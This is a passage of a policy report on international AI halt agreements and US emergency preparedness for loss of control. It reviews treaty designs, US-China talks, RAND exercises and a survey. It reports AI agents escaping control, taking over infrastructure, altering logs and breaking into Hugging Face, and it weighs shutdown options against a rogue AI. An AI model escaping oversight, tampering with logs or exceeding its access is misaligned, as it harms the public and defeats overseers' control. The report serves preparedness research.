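Negotiators also have to decide when a halt would end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specified the conditions under which its purpose would be complete. Most only set out how a dissatisfied country can leave.

An AI agreement needs more than that because the countries would be giving up large economic benefits. They would also have different reasons for signing. If the purpose is to prevent loss of control, the limits could rise once researchers knew how to align more capable models, but progress in alignment would not justify raising them if the purpose is to preserve the military balance. Two governments could agree on a limit of 10²⁴ operations and discover this disagreement only when one of them wanted to raise the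 limit.

Finke says any condition for relaxing the limits should track the actual risk, be easy to verify, respect national sovereignty and have precedents. These aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but the danger might be just as great when it arrives, and companies confident that the limits would lapse could spend the final year preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the risk better, but governments might not accept its verdict. Companies that would profit from ending the limits would also try to satisfy the wording of the condition without reducing the risk.

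Finke recommends starting with a fixed period in which a new organization would work out the conditions for safe development. This lets governments sign something definite before the science is settled. It also postpones the hardest argument, and the organization might still have no answer when the period ends.

MIRI's draft has no end date. It suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as several years of success in alignment research and strong protection against misuse, but leaves the details open.

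Finke and MIRI also disagree about how easily a country should be able to leave the treaty. Finke proposes four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long, so a country that saw an outsider start building one could leave in time to respond. MIRI would require twelve months' notice and make the departing country either disable its registered chips and chipmaking equipment or hand control of them to the council.

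MIRI's version would make a sudden race less likely, but few governments would agree in advance to give up their AI industry. A country that wanted to leave might cheat instead. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite UN sanctions, which shows that a withdrawal clause can do little to stop a government that accepts the consequences.

### The US-China talks of 2026

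The United States and China have begun talking about AI, but they are far from agreeing to any of these designs. In 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

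The incident channel is the more practical of the two. If an escaped American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital network, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by Cyber Command. US officials could quickly call to explain what had happened and help Chinese engineers block the agent. The officials running the channel would need to know which incidents to report, how much they may reveal and whom to call at the company concerned. The United States is still building a system for companies to report such incidents to Washington, so news of one could take a long time to reach Beijing.

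Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

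A spoken understanding between leaders has some value because officials on both sides can cite it when proposing something more specific. But nobody can verify compliance with a promise that has no text. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switched the system on. None of the reported statements limits AI training or requires either country to register chips or admit inspectors.

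MIRI's draft describes six stages that could lead to its full agreement and beyond. The first consists of joint declarations, chip tracking and early work on verification. The second adds secure channels, annual confidential reports on the most important AI systems and notice of large training runs. The 2026 talks have produced part of a declaration and the announcement of a channel. Advance notice of training runs would be a sensible next step, because it would show whether each government could collect reliable information from its own companies. American officials might find they could not, since developers have no general duty to notify them of training runs.

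The planned restrictions on chip sales and the CIA's briefings to AI companies make it harder for Beijing to believe that Washington wants mutual limits. Neither rules out an agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other throughout the Cold War and still signed arms control treaties.

### The State Department's capacity

The State Department would normally lead the negotiations. Its most visible AI work in 2026 was Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. According to Tanner and colleagues, the group had 24 signatories after its second summit in June, and 34 countries joined the United States in a statement that favored economic growth through AI. This shows that State can quickly assemble a coalition around trade and investment, but not that the same countries would agree to accept inspectors.

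One Pax Silica project could help with verification. The State Department is offering grants for a system that would confirm the origin of chip and critical mineral shipments and speed them through customs, starting with a trial in Panama. The system's purpose is commercial, but its records could also show where AI chips went. The records would cover only participating countries and companies, so they would miss smugglers.

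The State Department has been less prominent in talks about safety. In July 2026, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with all 193 member states. The United States took part at the working level, and an adviser from the White House science office gave its remarks. Meanwhile, China was building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement to create it. If the United States later wanted an inspection body, it might have to negotiate over which organization should host it.

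Secretary Rubio was still also acting National Security Advisor in June. Holding both jobs could speed up decisions but leaves him less time for a long technical negotiation. A team negotiating limits with China would need expertise in areas such as chip engineering and drafting inspection rules, and much of that expertise is in the Energy Department, NSA and the companies.

Taiwan would be an early problem for treaty negotiators, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips and Beijing does not accept Taiwan as a separate party to treaties. MIRI's draft points to a nuclear precedent in which Taiwan, though outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. American diplomats could propose a similar arrangement for chip factories, though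 China has much more at stake in those than in Taiwan's reactors.

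## Exercises, emergency plans and surveys of practitioners

If an AI emergency began before governments had signed any agreement, American officials would have hours or days to respond with the plans and people they already had. Researchers have tried to predict that response by writing scenarios, running exercises with officials and asking practitioners what they expect.

### The 2024 study of federal preparedness

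Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, wrote three scenarios and examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to each:

1. An AI company loses control of a system that it uses to automate its own research.
2. A foreign government steals the weights of a similar system, probably with an insider's help.
3. A company tests a model's safeguards and then publishes its weights. Within months someone finds a cheap way around the safeguards, and the model helps people make biological weapons.

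In the first and most detailed scenario, the company's previous model made its research two to three times faster, and the new one makes it ten times faster. This leads to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that people can no longer follow the work. The safety staff ask for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because a less careful competitor might build the same thing. Some employees are worried enough to warn the government but don't know whom to contact. By the end, earlier versions of the AI have designed most of the security around it.

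Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt further development of the system, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together within 48 hours of seeing the warning signs. They speculate that over the following weeks to years, the President might nationalize the most dangerous research and seek an agreement with China. The 48-hour steps are sensible, but halting development requires an order that no statute clearly authorizes, and Wasil and colleagues do not say which office would give it. They concentrate on prevention for the other two scenarios, in which the weights have already left the company.

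They expected the government to have trouble well before it reached that list. Under President Biden's reporting rules, a company whose engineers noticed an alarming AI capability outside a formal safety test had no duty to tell the government. A junior official who did receive a warning might not know where to send it, and a senior official might dismiss it because the ability to do AI research sounds less dangerous than the ability to design pathogens.

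The table compares their main recommendations with the situation in December 2026.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular interviews with developers' employees | No known federal program |
| A hotline staffed by AI security specialists | The Super Intelligence Force is building a reporting system for companies |
| Government auditors inside AI companies | Proposed in a draft bill |
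| An AI emergency preparedness office | None; the Force coordinates policy |
| Emergency plans with defined triggers | Voluntary guidance for companies; no published federal plan |
| Regular drills | Research organizations run exercises with officials |
| Protection of model weights | Partnerships with willing companies, under NSPM-11 |
| A clear division of responsibilities | Still unsettled |
| Fast communication with other governments | US-China incident channel announced in September |

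The government has made progress on several of these gaps but has not fully closed any. It has less power over reporting than in 2024 because Biden's rules are no longer in force.

### Deciding that it is an emergency

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that nobody had set clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Experts disagreed about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs were best. Waiting for certainty is risky because containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

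*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes sorting catastrophic incidents by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". This distinction is useful for planning because the only way to prepare for the impossible kind is to reduce the number of systems an AI could attack. But officials probably could not tell in the first hours which kind they faced.

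*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior policymakers, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 policymakers played Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a state-funded developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem, when they could have been responding. They also had no reliable way to evaluate the model themselves, so they had to depend on the developer's account of its risks.

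Acting against FlowGPT's developer would have meant admitting a government failure and damaging a strategic asset. In the second half of the exercise, another developer released an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer could no longer solve the problem.

Unlike the players, American officials have CAISI and NSA to test models. But the officials could face the same political difficulty, because the armed forces increasingly depend on the companies that the government might have to stop. Agreeing on thresholds beforehand, as the European officials recommended, would make it harder for a company or a worried minister to argue that an incident doesn't count.

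### A rogue AI in the Situation Room

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's most relevant American exercise, in which an AI has already escaped. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the Cabinet-level officials who advise the President in a crisis. Each two-hour session required no preparation.

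Of the 50 players in the four groups, seven were current or former senior government principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, but only one person in the third had.

At the start of the story, a cyberattack has taken over autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

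In the first half, every group argued about who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If it was China, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, the United States would have to work with China immediately to lock down networks, which it could hardly do while mobilizing against China in the Taiwan Strait. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed players toward more aggressive responses.

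The groups therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A group that started with these steps could put off the decision about China until it had better evidence.

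All four groups also wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could do this selectively. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or which infrastructure to unplug first, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies own most of the relevant machines, and foreign manufacturers made many of the robots. Some players suggested building physical switches into such robots, because an AI that controls a robot's software could ignore a command to stop.

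Once they knew the attacker was an AI, all the groups wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted backup systems for essential services and a back channel to China that was already in place. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet connections they would need to organize any of this. Two groups discussed the public's role and could not agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

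An exercise like this reveals conflicts between plans better than it measures real capabilities. The players said they lacked a way to attack a rogue AI, but a two-hour game cannot show whether Cyber Command has one they didn't know about. RAND also chose a very difficult case, in which the AI was already everywhere by the second half, so almost any response would have looked inadequate.

Repeating exercises with different groups and scenarios helps separate general problems from those specific to one scenario. According to Girven, who helps run the series, RAND has held 52 sessions of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. The capabilities needed vary with the danger. In Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, the proposed capabilities included biological surveillance and monitoring of how dangerous technology spreads.

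The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* also describes a simulation in which participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Signs of foreign interference appeared later. This scenario is closer than RAND's to the first hours of a real accident, when the main question would be whether anything serious had happened.

### Last-resort options and their costs

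*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines some of the RAND players' more drastic ideas in closer technical detail. It considers an AI that has spread worldwide and threatens human well-being and the government's survival. It covers only options with global reach that the United States might carry out quickly and alone, which excludes cutting the power to a data center, a much better response to an AI that had not yet spread.

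One option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. At its strongest, a pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimeter long, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside to a tenth, and many data centers would offer similar protection. Nobody can know how much damage the pulses would actually do without trying it.

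The number of warheads is another problem. One explosion produces at least three-quarters of the maximum field strength over only about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometers, would take about 150. Neighboring explosions would also have to be separated in time so that the atmosphere could recover.

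Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the operation for a first strike and might retaliate. The pulses could also wreck the power grids that people would need to fight the AI, and the AI might survive in shielded machines or restore itself from backups. Vermeer concludes that the option is probably not viable.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, and Vermeer considers three ways to attempt it:

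- *Withdraw the routes.* Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest international providers all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up new routes through smaller networks.
- *Disable the directory.* The domain name system translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this the more practical choice. However, other computers keep copies of the directory that would work for about a day, and an AI could simply use the numbers.
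- *Disconnect the cables.* Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, along with satellites and private connections that would keep some routes open.

All three would interrupt banking, public safety and many other services. They would slow the AI's spread but not remove it from machines it was already on, and people would have to clean up those machines without the internet.

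Vermeer's last option is to fight the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built them. A hunter/killer AI that people can reliably control may be too restricted to win, but giving it more freedom could turn it into a second rogue AI. Its operators could, however, give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to break into computers one by one.

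These options could be combined, with a partial internet shutdown keeping the AI from spreading while a hunter removed it, but Vermeer doubts that even this would be sufficient. A more practical step is for countries and companies to agree on procedures beforehand, so that many of them could isolate local systems at the same time. This would do less damage than a single last-resort action by the US government. Because the global options are weak, a prompt shutdown inside the developer's own data center is more valuable.

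### Finding experts in time

All these responses need specialists, and the government employs few of them. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O’Brien, Williams and colleagues, November 2025), a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and two partners, examines how to bring outside experts into government during a crisis. It describes seven crises that could happen within two to five years, including AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure and a failure of an AI defense system that leads to military escalation.

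The full text, which the Institute for Law & AI also published, divides the necessary experts into eight categories:

- foundational research and safety engineering
- evaluating models and testing them with simulated attacks
- interactions among several AI agents
- engineering and hardware
- defense against adversaries
- security of applications
- data integrity and forensics
- system safety and risk management

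Responding to the hypothetical Friday evening accident would require most of these skills. Forensic specialists would have to reconstruct what the agents did from logs the agents might have altered, hardware engineers would have to check that the chips were idle, and someone who understood groups of agents would have to judge whether the remaining ones could restart the process. A cybersecurity team excellent at catching human hackers might lack several of these skills.

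O'Brien and colleagues found capable teams in the federal government, but these are often small and overworked, and they lack the range of skills needed for a crisis that crosses several fields. Most of the experts work for companies, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers, or independently. The government can already borrow them through, for example, temporary consulting appointments and exchanges under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. But federal hiring typically takes months, and experts may also need a security clearance before they can see the evidence.

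Conflict-of-interest rules cause further delay because the people best qualified to investigate an accident at OpenAI probably work for OpenAI or its competitors. OpenAI's staff have a stake in the findings, and the company would not want a competitor's engineers reading its code. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* adds that limits on pay and rules requiring officials to sell certain investments make government jobs less attractive. An engineer with valuable shares in an AI company could lose a lot of money by joining the government for even a few weeks.

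Several of the remedies would have to be in place before a crisis. O'Brien and colleagues want agencies to list the experts they already have, sign contracts they can activate immediately, and set up a reserve of outside specialists with clearances. They also recommend faster clearance procedures. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* suggests giving interim clearances to the technologists OPM is now recruiting, to avoid months of waiting. It also warns that requiring agencies, rather than OPM, to hire and pay these recruits could slow the program.

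The expert reserve that President Trump ordered in NSPM-11 adopts part of this approach. No public report on its progress seems to have appeared since the October deadline for starting it. The White House text on the reserve does not cover clearances, pay or how quickly members must be available, and these details will largely determine whether it is useful in an emergency. An earlier reserve stalled, judging by the title of the Washington Examiner's *Will Trump’s AI talent reserve succeed where the last one stalled?*

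IAPS had proposed a more specific version earlier in 2026. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino call for a reserve of cleared experts whom agencies could activate as special government employees. A Rapid Emergency Assessment Council for Threats, or REACT, would call on them to assess the threat and the response plans whenever an incident passed a defined level of severity. The DNI would also develop warning indicators that would trigger particular responses when they reached certain levels.

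This playbook would address two of the problems in the European exercises, the lack of thresholds and the reliance on the developer's own account. But the government would first need the common severity scale that NIST, NSA and CISA have left for later. REACT would also be limited to assessing and advising. Rosen and Covino's examples of triggered responses are stronger export controls and more investment in automated defenses, neither of which would stop a training run that was already out of control.

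Even a good reserve of experts would arrive too late to help in the first hours. The September 2026 escape at OpenAI was over within three hours of the alert, and few outside experts could have reached the company's systems by then. The reserve would be more useful over the following days, when officials need an independent opinion on whether the AI has really stopped and whether it is safe to restart.

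### What practitioners believe

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports a survey of 111 practitioners conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology. The respondents included civilian officials, military officers, and academic and technical experts. Eighty-seven percent were working or had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. Each received more than 70 questions on subjects such as timelines, warfare, policy, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

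Sixty-three percent of respondents expect systems resembling artificial general intelligence by 2032, and 80 percent expect them by 2035. Respondents expect superintelligence about five years after that. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and 87 percent put the chance at 10 percent or higher. One in four gave at least a 10 percent chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050.

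Estimates of the probability of loss of control varied widely, with the middle half running from 15 to 75 percent. Respondents also disagreed about what form a loss of control would take and whether anyone would notice it in time, so some may have imagined a brief escape and others a permanent disaster. They were similarly divided on how much risk is acceptable, but 61 percent of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept.

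When asked about the greatest threats from advanced AI, 72 percent of respondents included misuse by adversaries in their top three, and 39 percent said they were concerned about people gradually giving up control to AI. This matches the priorities of the agencies, which have done more about foreign hackers than about accidents at American companies.

The answers about emergency response are the most relevant to a halt. Respondents said that no institutional mechanism exists for acting on a warning sign of loss of control. Twenty-six percent thought operators would find it difficult or impossible to detect that an AI agent had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behavior, while 48 percent said this would depend entirely on how the operators had set up the system. The most common complaints about defenses against AI threats were slow response (59 percent), legal and regulatory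 frameworks (48 percent) and coordination between government and companies (38 percent).

These figures are beliefs, and experienced officials can be wrong about AI timelines or unaware of another agency's secret plans. Their opinion that no mechanism exists deserves more weight than their forecasts, because many of them would expect to be part of one. The sample may lean toward people who already take AI seriously, since more than 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned against building superintelligence without proof that it is safe. Even in a random sample of 111 people, a result near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about nine points, so small differences could be due to chance.

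Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected responses from April 30 to July 15. The order against Anthropic's models came during that period, but OpenAI did not disclose that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face until six days after it ended, so a survey today might find more concern about accidents.

Respondents agreed most strongly about limits on AI in nuclear weapons. The table shows support for several proposed limits.

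| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| Only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous AI control of nuclear command systems | 89% |
| No autonomous military action | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal action without human authorization | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

In the emergency that RAND's players faced, a hunter/killer AI would have to break into thousands of computers and delete its opponent faster than people could approve each step. Two-thirds of the respondents would forbid this. Officials who want both this limit and a hunter/killer AI would need to decide in advance who could make an exception and how to switch the AI off afterwards.
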